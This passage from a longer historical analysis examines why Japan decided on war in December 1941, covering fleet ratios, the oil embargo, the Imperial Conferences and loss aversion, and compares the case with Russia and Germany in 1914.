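In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleships and aircraft carriers to 60 per cent of American or British strength, a ratio of 5:5:3. In return, the Americans agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, so their fleet would have to fight far from a well-defended base. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships and allowed Japan close to 70 per cent of the American total in those classes, though only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese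 officers still thought the treaties left the country unsafe. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

Japan then built warships quickly while the United States was still rebuilding after years of low spending. *Admiral Nagano Osami and the Japanese Navy's Decision for War* notes that Nagano's appointment as chief of the Naval General Staff in April 1941 coincided with intelligence that Japan had reached 70 per cent of American naval strength. Two new large carriers joined the fleet in August and September. By the start of the war, the navy thought the real figure was nearer 75 per cent because it believed the Americans had many more obsolete ships.

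These figures compared Japan's fleet with the whole American navy, much of which was in the Atlantic. Morton writes that by 1940 Japan had a stronger navy than the combined American and British fleets in the Pacific. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, another of the post-war Japanese monographs, shows that the Japanese navy even overestimated the American fleet in the Pacific, at 11 battleships and five carriers when it had nine and three. Japan's advantage there would last only while Germany kept the rest of the American fleet occupied.

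The 70 per cent rule also measured Japan's chances in one great battle and was little guide to the war that would follow. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano (1941) expected to win such a battle if the Americans came to him, but thought they would then fight a long war and rely on their industry. The rule also fitted the attack on Pearl Harbor badly, because Japan sent its own carriers across the ocean to fight near the enemy's main base.

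### What the Americans had ordered

Roosevelt signed the Two-Ocean Navy Act on 19 July 1940, a month after France fell. The Act authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, which would enlarge the American navy by some 70 per cent and allow it to fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once. Japan's entire combat fleet totalled just over one million tons. Large warships took about three years to build, so most of the new American ships would not arrive before 1943.

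The Japanese navy could therefore see roughly when its position would collapse. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War* reports that at the end of 1941 the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, while Japan had less than 320,000. The navy thought Japan would struggle to build 200,000 tons a year and could not exceed 300,000 even with the whole economy devoted to the effort. American capacity was well over three times Japan's, and the navy thought it could reach five or six times without much difficulty.

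The next table compares the navy's forecasts with a simple calculation, which starts with a Japanese fleet of one million tons at 70 per cent of American strength. Japan then adds 200,000 tons a year, the United States builds either three or six times as much, and neither side loses any ships. The figure historians usually quote is 65 per cent for 1942.

| End of year | Navy's forecast of Japanese strength | If the Americans build three times as much | If the Americans build six times as much |
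|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70 to 75 per cent | 70 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 1942 | About 65 per cent | 59 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 1943 | About 50 per cent at best | 53 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 1944 | 30 per cent or less | 50 per cent | 32 per cent |

The forecast stays close to the slower American rate until 1943 and then drops to the faster one, as the navy should have expected if the ships ordered in 1940 arrived together. Japan could have done little to change the result. Even if it had built the full 300,000 tons a year, it would have fallen to 38 per cent by the end of 1944 against the faster American rate.

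The forecast proved correct. By the end of 1943 the United States had commissioned seven large carriers of the new Essex class and nine smaller ones of the Independence class. Japan converted several ships into carriers but completed no purpose-built fleet carrier between September 1941 and March 1944. When the two fleets met in the Philippine Sea in June 1944, the Americans had 15 carriers to Japan's nine and about twice as many carrier aircraft.

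The monograph's aircraft figures are a reason to be cautious about its forecasts. It says the navy expected the United States to produce 47,900 aircraft in 1942 and 85,000 in 1943, and American factories produced 47,836 and 85,898. An estimate made in 1941 could hardly have been that accurate, so the officers who compiled the monograph after the war may have used figures they learned later, and may have improved the fleet forecasts in the same way. But the general prediction does not depend on their memory, because Navy Minister Shigetaro Shimada told the Liaison Conference on 1 November 1941 that the navy had a very good chance with the existing ratio, but could have little confidence in victory if the war went into a third year.

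### Why early December

On 6 September Nagano told the conference both that Japan was using up its oil and other materials every day and that, by the second half of 1942, American preparations would have advanced so far that Japan would find them difficult to oppose. Either problem alone might have left Japan with a reason to wait. With plenty of oil, the navy could have watched the American programme for another year in case the United States entered the war in Europe. With a steady fleet ratio, the government could have drawn on its oil reserve while it bargained for more, knowing that it could fight on similar terms if the talks failed.

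The army and navy had wanted to move earlier than December. On 24 September their chiefs of staff asked for a decision by 15 October so that operations could begin in mid-November. After the change of government, ministries and staffs reconsidered the timing, comparing an attack in late 1941 with one in about March 1942. *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"* (1941) records their answers.

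The study of foreign relations favoured March. The officials thought that by then the Soviet Union would have moved more troops from the Far East to fight Germany, and Britain would be busy defending itself and the Middle East. But Imperial General Headquarters replied that a delay until March would make an offensive "absolutely impossible", and the studies settled on early December at the latest.

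Headquarters based much of its case on how fast the Americans and British were reinforcing their bases. Air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by just over 10 per cent in two months, and eleven more airfields were due early in the new year. The garrisons of the Philippines and Malaya were gaining about 4,000 men a month. On 5 November General Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, put their strength at 102,000 to 112,000 men. At that rate, three more months would have added only 11 or 12 per cent. Headquarters expected the build-up to accelerate as relations worsened, but its own figures did not show that an attack in March would be impossible.

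The weather was a stronger reason to attack soon. Most of the first operations would be landings on distant coasts, and the north-east monsoon brings heavy seas to the eastern shore of Malaya. The carriers bound for Hawaii would have to refuel in the North Pacific, where winter storms could make that impossible. In spring, military operations would again become possible in Siberia and the northern Pacific, and Japan might have to fight in the north and south at once. The high command therefore wanted to complete the southern campaign over the winter.

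An attack in early December suited all of these calculations. Japanese forces could hope to take the key points in the south by March or April, before the Soviet Union was likely to threaten them. The first southern oil would arrive around June, when Suzuki expected the reserve to run out, and before the point when Nagano thought American preparations would become hard to oppose. The timing looks less inevitable if Japan had two years of oil, since it could then have waited until the following winter. But by then it would have had less fuel, a worse fleet ratio and stronger defences to attack.

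### A falling stock and a rising army

German leaders had no measure as definite as Japan's oil reserve. Their forecast for 1917 depended on Russian revenue, French loans, railway construction and the quality of Russian officers, any of which might fall short. If the forecast was wrong by a few years, Germany would still have had an army and a railway network in the meantime. Japan's fleet could not fight without fuel, whatever the ratio of warships. Japanese officials disagreed about the month in which the oil would run out, but nobody could reasonably hope that it would last indefinitely.

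In the earlier two-state example, a declining state that saw only a one-in-four chance of the shift chose to wait. German leaders could plausibly have been that doubtful about Russia's rise, but Japanese leaders could not have been that doubtful about running short of oil while the embargo lasted. The American fleet was a less certain danger, since shipyards can fall behind or a war in the Atlantic can absorb new ships. But the Americans had already authorised and begun to build many of the ships that worried the Japanese navy, whereas much of Russia's Great Programme was still a plan in July 1914.

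In another respect, the oil shortage was easier to end than Russian growth, because the United States could have released Japanese funds and sent tankers, while no foreign government could reverse Russia's growth. But Japan would then have depended on American oil in 1943 or 1944, when its fleet might have been only half or a third as strong as America's. This was a severe form of the commitment problem, because if Washington stopped the oil again, Japan would be much less able to seize a replacement than in 1941.

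The order of events suggests that oil did more than the fleet ratio to turn this fear into a deadline. The Two-Ocean Navy Act became public in July 1940, but Japan did not go to war that year. Within six weeks of the freeze, an Imperial Conference had agreed that Japan would decide on war if diplomacy still showed little hope of success by early October. Japan had waited partly because it had no detailed plan in 1940 for fighting several Western powers at once. But the navy had also tolerated the prospect of a worse ratio while it could still buy fuel.

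Japan had done much to create both problems. By leaving the naval treaties, it freed the United States to build warships with an industrial base about ten times as large as Japan's. The Washington ratio that Japanese officers resented had guaranteed them 60 per cent of American tonnage in battleships and carriers, twice the ratio the navy expected to have overall by 1944. Germany's conquest of France prompted the Two-Ocean Navy Act, but the Americans wanted a large fleet in the Pacific as well mainly because of Japan's expansion in Asia. The war in China used up oil that the navy needed, and the move into southern Indochina led to the freeze. Japan could probably have got its oil back by leaving China and Indochina, as the American terms of November required.

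## Why Japan chose a war it expected to lose if it lasted

Japanese leaders considered leaving China, which would probably have ended the embargo, but rejected the idea. They also discussed how a war with the United States might end, and none of them claimed to know how to win a long one. Much of the evidence comes from General Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, whose notes on the policy conferences are translated in *Japan's Decision for War*. Sugiyama favoured war, but his notes are detailed enough to show who objected and how they came to give way.

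### How a deadline for talks became a date for war

The conference of 2 July approved the move into southern Indochina and declared that Japan would not hesitate to fight Britain and the United States. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* argues that the threat really concerned Britain, because a later clause left open when and how Japan would use force against the Americans. According to JACAR's *The 5th Imperial Conference*, a summary by a Japanese government archive, the conference also discussed whether to join Germany's new war against the Soviet Union. Yoshimichi Hara, who led the Privy Council, a body that advised the emperor, asked most of the questions at the imperial conferences.

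The strong wording had consequences two weeks later, when Admiral Koshiro Oikawa agreed to stay on as navy minister only if Konoe's new cabinet followed the July policy strictly and completed its preparations for war with Britain and the United States.

The army and navy staffs first proposed the policy of 6 September. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a post-war Japanese monograph hosted by ibiblio, explains that the services could not prepare in earnest without the emperor's approval, and that they wanted a date to prepare for. The conference therefore gave diplomacy until early October. JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference* says that Japan would then go to war immediately if the Americans had not met its demands. But the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, a translation from the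 Tokyo war crimes trial, says only that Japan would "forthwith decide upon war". In October, Konoe relied on this difference between going to war and deciding on it when he argued that the government still had a choice.

Hirohito had doubts about the proposal. According to Konoe's memoir, Hirohito questioned the two chiefs of staff on 5 September, the day before the conference. Sugiyama told him that the army could finish the southern campaign in about three months. Hirohito reminded him that in 1937 Sugiyama had expected to settle matters in China within a month. Sugiyama blamed the size of China, and Hirohito asked whether the Pacific was not even larger.

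Nagano then compared Japan to a sick man who needed a quick decision about an operation. Without the operation he would slowly decline, and with it he might die but had some hope of recovery. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a blog post, places the comparison at the conference itself and gives the operation a 30 per cent chance of success. Konoe's memoir gives no odds, and Nagano did not use the comparison in his prepared statement to the conference, so the figure is doubtful. In making the comparison, Nagano assumed that Japan would decline unless it went to war, which was the point in dispute.

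At the conference Hara asked whether diplomacy still came first, and Oikawa assured him that it did. Hirohito, who normally said nothing at these meetings, read a poem in which his grandfather asked why storms should trouble the world when all the seas are brothers. He then approved the policy unchanged.

On 12 October, Konoe met four ministers at his house to try to escape the deadline. He and the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, thought the Americans might agree if Japan gave way on keeping troops in China. Tojo, who was still war minister, saw no prospect of a settlement. Oikawa said Japan must choose war or diplomacy and left the choice to Konoe. According to JACAR, Konoe called this a "complete avoidance of responsibility". When Konoe said he could not take responsibility for a war, Tojo pointed out that Konoe had attended the September conference and agreed to its decision.

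The ministers approved further talks, but only if Japan kept its troops in China and the gains it had made there. Nomura, the ambassador in Washington, had already reported that those troops were the most important issue left. Two days later Tojo argued that a government unable to carry out the September decision ought to resign, and Konoe soon did. Konoe had accepted a deadline for diplomacy, and when it passed, Tojo could use it to bring down the government.

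Hirohito told Tojo, the new prime minister, to reconsider the whole question without regard to the September decision. The review covered whether Japan could fight only the Dutch and British, wait until March, or accept the American terms. It ended with three options: keep the peace even if talks failed, go to war at once, or negotiate until a fixed date while preparing for war.

Ministers and chiefs of staff argued over these options on 1 November until after midnight. The finance minister, Okinori Kaya, asked whether the navy could win if Japan stayed at peace and the American fleet attacked in three years. Nagano said nobody knew, and put the chance of such an attack at fifty-fifty. Kaya and Shigenori Togo, the new foreign minister, doubted the Americans would attack and saw no need to fight now. Nagano answered that Japan could not count on this, and that the enemy would be stronger in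 three years. Kaya then asked when Japan could fight and win. Nagano said now, because the time for war would not come later. *Japan's Decision for War* takes the title of its last part from this remark.

Kaya had found the weak point in the argument. If the United States was not going to attack, Japan was choosing between a war and a peace in which it would have to take American wishes much more seriously, not between a war in 1941 and a worse one in 1944. But neither Kaya nor Togo was willing to break up the government, and both accepted the third option the next day. Togo did get the talks extended to the end of November, although the army had wanted to stop them on the 13th.

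The Imperial Conference of 5 November ratified this compromise. Japan would begin the war in early December unless the talks succeeded by midnight on 30 November. Tojo told the conference he feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" after two or three years if it did nothing. War now looked inevitable to Hara, though he worried that the United States might make peace with Germany and leave Japan isolated. Tojo promised to take care that the war did not become a racial one.

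By 1 December the carriers had been at sea for five days, and little remained to decide at the last conference. Hara asked whether the American demand that Japan leave China included Manchuria, which Japan had seized in 1931. Togo believed it did but was not sure. Hara said any further concession would cancel what Japan had won in its war with China in 1894. He was certain of early victories but thought a long war would be extremely difficult. He consented because he saw no alternative, and Hirohito did not speak.

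### The forecasts of defeat

Several groups of Japanese officials had already forecast how a long war would go. The best known group belonged to the Total War Research Institute, which the government had founded in 1940 to study national mobilisation. In the summer of 1941, about 35 of its students, mostly young officials and officers, formed a mock cabinet and simulated a war for Southeast Asia's resources. They predicted early victories, followed by heavy shipping losses, exhaustion, a Soviet attack and defeat.

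The students reported to Konoe and Tojo in late August. Naoki Inose reconstructed the exercise in a 1983 book using participants' recollections. In his account, Tojo called it a study done at a desk and said that real wars did not follow plans and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either. He also told the students not to discuss their findings. *Shift of Emphasis* notes that the institute supplied studies but did not advise the government, so Tojo could easily set the result aside.

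The army had an economic research group under Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru. One of its economists, Hiromi Arisawa, later recalled that Sugiyama found no fault with the group's analysis of American and British strength but ordered the report burned because its conclusion contradicted national policy. The economic historian Kuniaki Makino, who located surviving copies, doubts this story. He points out that informed readers already knew how much larger the American economy was, and that the group had also identified Allied shipping as a weakness that Germany and Japan might exploit. An officer who wanted war could therefore find some support in its research.

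Colonel Hideo Iwakuro, who returned from Washington that August, told audiences in Tokyo that the United States made about twenty times as much steel as Japan. The army soon posted him to a regiment in Indochina. About two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Combined Fleet and had conceived the attack, also warned that Japan must not start a war with "so little chance of success", according to Record.

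The Planning Board was more optimistic by the autumn. Suzuki told the November conference that, with the resources of the south, Japan had an excellent prospect of sustaining a long war. Yet his estimates from a few days earlier left almost no margin. He expected Japan to have only 150,000 tons of oil in store at the end of the second year, and to lose 800,000 to 1,000,000 tons of merchant ships a year while building about 600,000. Losses in 1944 were more than three times his upper estimate, at over three million tons.

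Tojo dismissed the institute's exercise, but the leaders already accepted that a long war would probably go badly. The studies forecast only how a war would go, but the leaders wanted war because they thought peace would ruin the country within two years. A prediction of defeat in the third or fourth year therefore did little to deter them.

### How Japan hoped the war would end

On 13 November, eight days after setting the date for going to war, the government adopted a plan for ending it. Japanese forces would destroy the American, British and Dutch bases in East Asia, take the oil and other resources of the south, and hold the area against counter-attack. Russett describes the aim as an almost impregnable line of defence that would make an American advance slow and bloody. If the main American fleet came west, the Japanese navy would try to destroy it.

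None of this would force the United States to make peace, so the plan depended on breaking its will to fight. Japan would help Germany and Italy defeat Britain by cutting it off from Australia and India, and would ask them to tighten the blockade of Britain and invade if they could. Britain's defeat would leave the Americans without their main ally. Japanese propaganda would try to convince them that a war in Asia was pointless, and Japan might offer them tin, rubber and some arrangement over the Philippines. The plan listed moments when Japan might seek peace, such as the end of the southern campaign, the surrender of the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek, or the collapse of Britain.

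Much of this depended on Germany, but Japan was not willing to give Germany the help it needed most. Ministers agreed to refuse if Germany asked Japan to attack the Soviet Union, even if refusing delayed a German declaration of war on the United States. They still wanted Germany to promise not to make a separate peace.

The table compares the main assumptions with what Japanese officials knew by early December, or learned soon afterwards.

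| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Japan could take the south in about five months | Singapore fell in ten weeks and the Dutch East Indies in three months, though the Philippines held out for five |
| Germany would defeat Britain or finish its war in the east | Germany had failed to invade Britain in 1940, and on 7 December it announced a halt on the eastern front |
| China would give in once Japan isolated it | China had fought on for more than four years, and American support for it was growing |
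| Americans would lose the will to fight | Gallup found 57 per cent of Americans willing to risk war to stop Japan's expansion in July, and 70 per cent by September |
| Japan could ship enough oil and ore home | The Planning Board expected to lose more merchant ships than it could build |

Only the first assumption was sound. The assumption about Germany was the most damaging one to get wrong, and Nomura had warned Tokyo about it. On 13 November he reported that the Americans believed Germany was weakening and the Soviet Union would hold. He expected a long war that the side with more endurance would win, whatever happened in the first battles. He advised waiting a month or two for the world situation to become clearer. Within a month the Soviet army was driving the Germans back from Moscow.

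The attack on Pearl Harbor also worked against the rest of the plan, which relied on the American public tiring of war. Russett finds that Japanese leaders did not analyse the attack's likely effect on American opinion at all. Secrecy made this worse. The high command had officially told only the war and navy ministers about the operation, so Togo and Kaya, the ministers most inclined to ask political questions, had no formal opportunity to ask how a surprise attack on American territory would weaken the public's will to fight.

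### Why they decided to fight

Scott Sagan (1988), in *The Origins of the Pacific War*, describes a long and painful Japanese debate between two repugnant alternatives, war and submission, and rejects the idea that Japan rushed thoughtlessly into national suicide. Russett also stresses that the decision took a long time and involved many people, which rules out one man's impulse as the explanation. Record agrees that Japan had to choose between economic suffocation and giving up its empire on the mainland, though he gives more weight to pride and thinks Japan's own stupidity in the 1930s had created the dilemma.

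These accounts explain well why intelligent men could recommend such a war. But the conferences, though long, barely discussed how it would end, while they examined the timing of the attack, the supply of steel and the date of the monsoon in detail. Sagan's argument explains the choice to fight in December instead of later better than it explains the choice to fight at all.

The psychology of loss helps explain that choice. Suppose that leaders count withdrawal from China as a loss of 60, defeat in war as a loss of 100, and a successful war as no loss. If the war has a 0.3 chance of success, its average loss is 70, so withdrawal is better. But people often feel each additional loss less than the one before. If the pain of a loss grows only with its square root, the pain of withdrawal is about 7.7 and the average pain of war is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the same leaders would choose war. They would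 fight at any chance of success above about 0.23, although war has the smaller average loss only above 0.4.

Makino uses this kind of reasoning to explain why Japan's leaders chose to fight despite the forecasts of defeat. It also matches Nagano's story of the patient. When Hirohito consulted the former prime ministers on 29 November, one of them, Admiral Mitsumasa Yonai, warned against risking the loss of everything all at once to avoid growing poor gradually. *Shift of Emphasis* says that the former prime ministers agreed war was inevitable, but it relies on Tojo's testimony at his trial. The diary of Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, records several of them expressing doubts.

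The calculation only works if leaders treat the occupied parts of China as already Japan's. Measured from 1936, before Japan invaded most of that territory, withdrawal would not have counted as a loss, and a war with a 0.7 chance of disaster would have looked absurd. In remarks that Russett quotes, Togo spoke of the gains of Japan's years of sacrifice, and Tojo of the fruits of the long war in China. They therefore saw the embargo as threatening a loss, while the Americans saw it as a way to make Japan return what it had taken.

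Rivalry between the services helps explain why nobody stopped the move toward war. For decades the navy had justified its ships and its share of steel by the need to fight the United States. Admitting that it could not win would have strengthened the army's claim to the money. According to Konoe's memoir, Tojo sent him word on the night of 14 October that the army would have to reconsider if the navy said openly that it did not want war. Oikawa never said so. On 1 November the participants spent much of the morning bargaining over how much steel the navy would receive.

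The war plan was a compromise of the same kind. The navy wanted to begin with the Philippines and then move on to Malaya. The army wanted to begin with Malaya and leave the Philippines until last, to delay war with the United States. They settled on attacking both at once, which satisfied both staffs but gave up the political advantage of the army's plan.

But rivalry between the army and navy cannot be the whole explanation, since they could also have compromised on peace. The main obstacle was the army's refusal to leave China. Its officers had built their political influence on the war there, and Tojo feared that extremists in the army would revolt if the government gave way. His fear was reasonable, because in the 1930s nationalist officers had murdered several politicians they thought too conciliatory. When Konoe's government fell, Tojo suggested an imperial prince as prime minister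 because he thought no one else could impose a compromise on the army.

Japan's refusal to leave China seems the most important of these explanations, because withdrawal was the only option that would have ended the oil shortage without a war. The fear of loss made the refusal feel natural, and rivalry between the services kept the navy from challenging it. Once Japan had ruled out withdrawal, there was a fairly strong case for fighting soon.

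### The alternatives

Tojo's government examined what would happen if Japan accepted the American terms. According to Sugiyama's notes, at the end of October everyone except Togo thought accepting would make Japan a third-rate country. Togo said things would improve if Japan accepted the terms with some conditions, and the others found his view strange. Nobody seems to have asked what a third-rate Japan would actually have lost. It would still have had Korea, Taiwan and its home industries. It might also have kept Manchuria, since Hara's question on 1 December showed that the government had never found out whether the American terms covered it.

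Withdrawal carried two serious risks. The army might have rebelled, although in August 1945 it obeyed Hirohito's order to surrender, and the officers who tried to stop the surrender failed within hours. Japan would also have depended on American oil while its fleet grew weaker relative to America's, so Washington could have demanded more later. But Japanese planners expected to lose a long war, and that would endanger Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria too. Japan lost all three in 1945. Withdrawal was politically very hard but possible, and by the leaders' own forecasts it was less dangerous than war.

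A partial settlement would have required smaller concessions from the army. In its final proposal, Plan B, Japan offered to advance no further in South-East Asia and to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to American interference in China. The historian Akira Iriye told Laurence Rees in an interview that Roosevelt was inclined to accept such a temporary arrangement before his government decided against it. In his note of 26 November, Hull asked for much more, including withdrawal from China, and Japanese ministers took the note as an ultimatum.

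Iriye thinks Japan could have answered with another offer, to leave China within a few years but keep Manchuria. Hull might have been willing to discuss this, though Iriye admits that there is no evidence of it. Japan's earlier proposal, Plan A, would have kept troops in parts of China for about 25 years, as JACAR's *The 7th Imperial Conference* records. Togo had wanted a much shorter period. Nomura also kept suggesting ways to continue the talks. On 26 November he told Tokyo that the end of the talks would not necessarily mean war with the United States, and a few days later he proposed a meeting in Honolulu, which Togo turned down.

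Even a successful truce would have given the Americans the months they wanted to prepare their defences and made Japan miss the winter season for its landings. That was a good reason to refuse if the government was determined to fight eventually. But the delay would have helped a government that wanted to avoid a ruinous war, because by January it would have known that Germany had failed to take Moscow. The December deadline left Japan no time to learn whether its assumption about Germany was still true.

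Japan could also have attacked only the Dutch and British possessions, which had the oil, rubber and tin it needed, but its leaders believed the United States would fight anyway. They pointed to American airfields and supplies in the region, and to talks between American, British and Dutch officers at Singapore. The navy feared that if Japan bypassed the Philippines, American ships and aircraft there could cut the route between the oil fields and Japan.

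Russett shows that Japan's leaders had guessed Roosevelt's intentions correctly, even though he had never given them a clear warning. In November Roosevelt's cabinet thought the country would support a war if Japan attacked Malaya or the East Indies. In early December he promised Britain armed support. On the morning of 7 December his secretaries of state, war and the navy agreed that the United States should fight if Britain did.

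But Roosevelt still needed Congress to declare war, and he expected to have to explain why an attack on Thailand threatened American security. He might have succeeded, but he would have led a more divided country into a war over European colonies. Japan's plan depended on Americans deciding that a war in Asia was not worth fighting, and the army's proposal to leave the Philippines until last would have given Japan the best chance of that. The proposal carried a serious military risk, since the Americans could have reinforced the islands while Japan was fighting elsewhere. Japan instead adopted a plan that reduced this risk for a few months but gave up most of the hope of a negotiated peace, and Congress declared war on 8 December with one vote against.

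## Why the rising powers did not calm the fear

Russia in 1914 and the United States in 1941 were both growing stronger relative to their rivals. If either had avoided war for two or three more years, it could have fought on better terms or got its way without fighting. A rising state should therefore be willing to concede a lot to delay a war. In the two-state example, the rising state was ready to give up a whole period's revenue, and the declining state attacked only because even that was not enough. But neither Russia in July 1914 nor the United States in the autumn of 1941 came close to offering the most it could have given. The commitment problem can explain why a generous offer might have failed, but it cannot explain why neither state made one.

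A rising state may refuse to pay because it doubts that its rival will fight, or because paying would weaken it in the future. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, handing over all the revenue for one period would certainly keep the peace. If the rising state hands it over, it has 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If it refuses and its rival does nothing, it also keeps some of this period's revenue, say 0.4, and has 7.6. If it refuses and its rival attacks, it has 2. Refusing makes sense only if the risk of war is below about 7 per cent. But suppose that giving way would also lose it an ally, so that its chance of winning never rose above 0.4. Giving way would then be worth only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and refusing would make sense at any risk below about 39 per cent.

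### Why Russia stopped giving way

Russian governments understood the case for waiting. Pyotr Stolypin, prime minister from 1906 to 1911, said the country needed twenty years of peace. Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909. In November 1912 the war minister, Sukhomlinov, wanted to mobilise part of the army against Austria-Hungary, but the prime minister, Kokovtsov, talked the Tsar out of it. Russia also pressed Serbia to give up its claim to a port on the Adriatic.

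Berlin had good reason to know that this patience was running out. On 4 December 1912, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Lichnowsky that Russia could not accept a second humiliation like that of 1909 and would fight if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, according to Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014).

In *Shifting power, preventive logic, and the response of the target* (2017), Levy and the historian William Mulligan ask why Russia did not keep delaying a confrontation in 1914. They argue that most Russian leaders wanted to avoid a clash until their army was stronger, but feared that abandoning Serbia would ruin Russia's credibility and lose it a position in the Balkans that it could not win back even when it was stronger.

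The ministers who met in St Petersburg on 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum, seem to have thought along these lines. In his memoirs, the finance minister, Peter Bark, recalled that Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, argued that Germany had treated earlier Russian concessions as weakness. Alexander Krivoshein, the influential agriculture minister, admitted that rearmament was incomplete but thought firmness was now more likely to keep the peace than another retreat. Bark wrote in exile, when he had reason to present his colleagues as reluctant, but their decisions were cautious as well as firm. They agreed to ask Vienna for more time and to advise Serbia not to resist an invasion, and they approved in principle the mobilisation of four military districts against Austria-Hungary.

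Serbia mattered to Russia's future strength. Bulgaria had moved towards Vienna and Berlin after its defeat in 1913, leaving Serbia as Russia's main partner in the Balkans. The Austro-Hungarian army had sixteen corps and mobilised eight of them against Serbia in July. If Serbia were no longer a threat, Austria-Hungary could send many of those troops against Russia in a later war, which would offset part of the Great Programme.

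A state that is rising overall can still lose ground in some areas by waiting. Russia, for example, was temporarily losing ground at sea. Most of its grain exports passed through the Turkish Straits, and British shipyards were about to deliver two modern battleships to the Ottoman navy. Russia would have nothing to match them in the Black Sea until 1915.

Levy and Mulligan explain well why Russian leaders would not abandon Serbia, but less well why they made so little effort to find a compromise. In the debate that Jervis and colleagues published, Trachtenberg finds that neither Russia nor France thought seriously about how to punish Serbia and curb its nationalists while leaving it independent. He also points out that governments compromise because they fear war, so they have little reason to offer concessions before the danger is obvious. He uses this to excuse Germany's delay, but it applies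 to Russia as well.

Sazonov did not think the risk was small either. When he heard about the ultimatum, he said it meant a European war. If he believed that, then on the figures above Russia should have given way even if it lost an ally. He may have valued the Balkans more highly than in the example, or expected France and perhaps Britain to give Russia a good chance of winning. Bobroff (2014) concludes that Russia's response turned a local Balkan war into a continental one. His title, *War accepted but unsought*, describes the ministers of 24 July fairly well.

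### What France wanted from Russia

France had its own reasons to want Russia to stand firm. Its generals relied on an early Russian attack to draw German troops from the west, and if Russia backed down over Serbia, the French could hardly be sure it would take risks for them. How a war began also mattered, because in the Moroccan crisis of 1911 Russian diplomats had warned that their public would not understand a war over a French colony. In a war that started in the Balkans, Russia would be fighting from the first day. Bülow had used the same reasoning about Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, so both alliances had some reason to prefer a Balkan quarrel to any other.

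Poincaré visited St Petersburg from 20 to 23 July and told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador there that Serbia had friends in Russia and that Russia had an ally in France. On 24 July the French ambassador, Maurice Paléologue, assured Sazonov that France would meet its obligations. Clark suggests that some French leaders also feared that Russia would grow so strong that it no longer needed France, which gave them a reason to test the alliance soon.

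French policy included some caution. On 30 July the prime minister, René Viviani, asked Russia to do nothing that might give Germany a pretext for mobilising, and the French army kept its troops about ten kilometres from the German border. But Viviani's request reached St Petersburg after a week of French assurances of support, and Russia ordered general mobilisation the same day. France wanted Germany to take the blame for any war, but that did not mean it wanted Russia to retreat.

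### What Russia could have promised

Meduza's *Dangers of a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) reports that Russian leaders first considered a partial mobilisation to put pressure on Vienna. The generals then persuaded Nicholas II that this would leave the empire exposed if Germany joined in. Nicholas offered Kaiser Wilhelm to freeze Russia's mobilisation if Austria-Hungary agreed not to attack Serbia, but Austria-Hungary had already declared war and shelled Belgrade. On 31 July he gave Wilhelm his "solemn word" that Russian troops would make no provocative move while talks with Austria continued.

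Tsar Nicholas may well have meant his promise. But his army would have kept assembling during the talks, and Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Wilhelm could have lost by accepting the promise even if he trusted Nicholas completely. Only halting the mobilisation would have helped, and Nicholas told him that this was technically impossible.

Calming Germany's fear of 1917 would have required a Russian promise about railways rather than Serbia. Railways suited such a promise quite well, because Russia could not have secretly laid a second track across Poland, and Germany would have had a year or more of warning if Russia had resumed building after a pause. But the French loans depended on Russia finishing the lines, which France wanted for the same reason that Germany feared them. To make the promise, Russia would have had to give up the loans and perhaps the alliance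 with France. No government seems to have proposed such a promise.

Distrust divided Germany and Russia more than incompatible aims did, because neither claimed much that the other possessed. But Austria-Hungary and Russia did have incompatible aims in Serbia, which Austria-Hungary wanted to crush or control and Russia would not allow it to do either. Better assurances between Germany and Russia might have removed the reason to welcome a war in 1914, but not the quarrel over Serbia that started it.

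### The Washington talks and the meeting that never took place

Hull and Nomura began their talks in the spring of 1941. Hull wanted Japan to accept four principles: respect for other countries' territory, non-interference in their affairs, equal trading rights, and no change to the status quo in the Pacific except by peaceful means. Japan could agree to these in the abstract, but they were hard to reconcile with the presence of its army in China.

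Reassuring Japan was only one of Roosevelt's aims in 1941, and for part of the year it was hardly an aim. Iriye told Rees that the Americans started the talks partly to gain time, because General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had said they could not fight on two fronts. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June, Roosevelt wanted above all to stop Japan attacking the Soviets from the east. Iriye thinks that from then until about September, Roosevelt relied on pressure and had little interest in negotiating.

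Konoe then asked to meet Roosevelt in person. Roosevelt liked the idea when he received it in August and suggested Juneau, Alaska. Hull and his advisers wanted agreement on China and the Tripartite Pact first, and Roosevelt told Nomura the same on 3 September. Three days later, on the evening of the conference that set the October deadline, Konoe dined in secret with the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, and said he fully accepted Hull's four principles. Grew urged Washington to agree to the meeting and warned that the alternative to Konoe was a military government. On 2 October Hull again asked for clearer terms, and Konoe resigned two weeks later.

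Hull had good reason to doubt that Konoe could deliver on an agreement. Konoe hoped to reach one abroad and cable it to the emperor, who would then order the army to accept it. Tojo had agreed to the meeting only on the condition that Konoe be prepared to lead the country into war if Roosevelt rejected Japan's position. The Americans had also broken Japan's main diplomatic code in 1940, as Record notes, so they knew something of what the Japanese government was planning while Konoe talked of peace.

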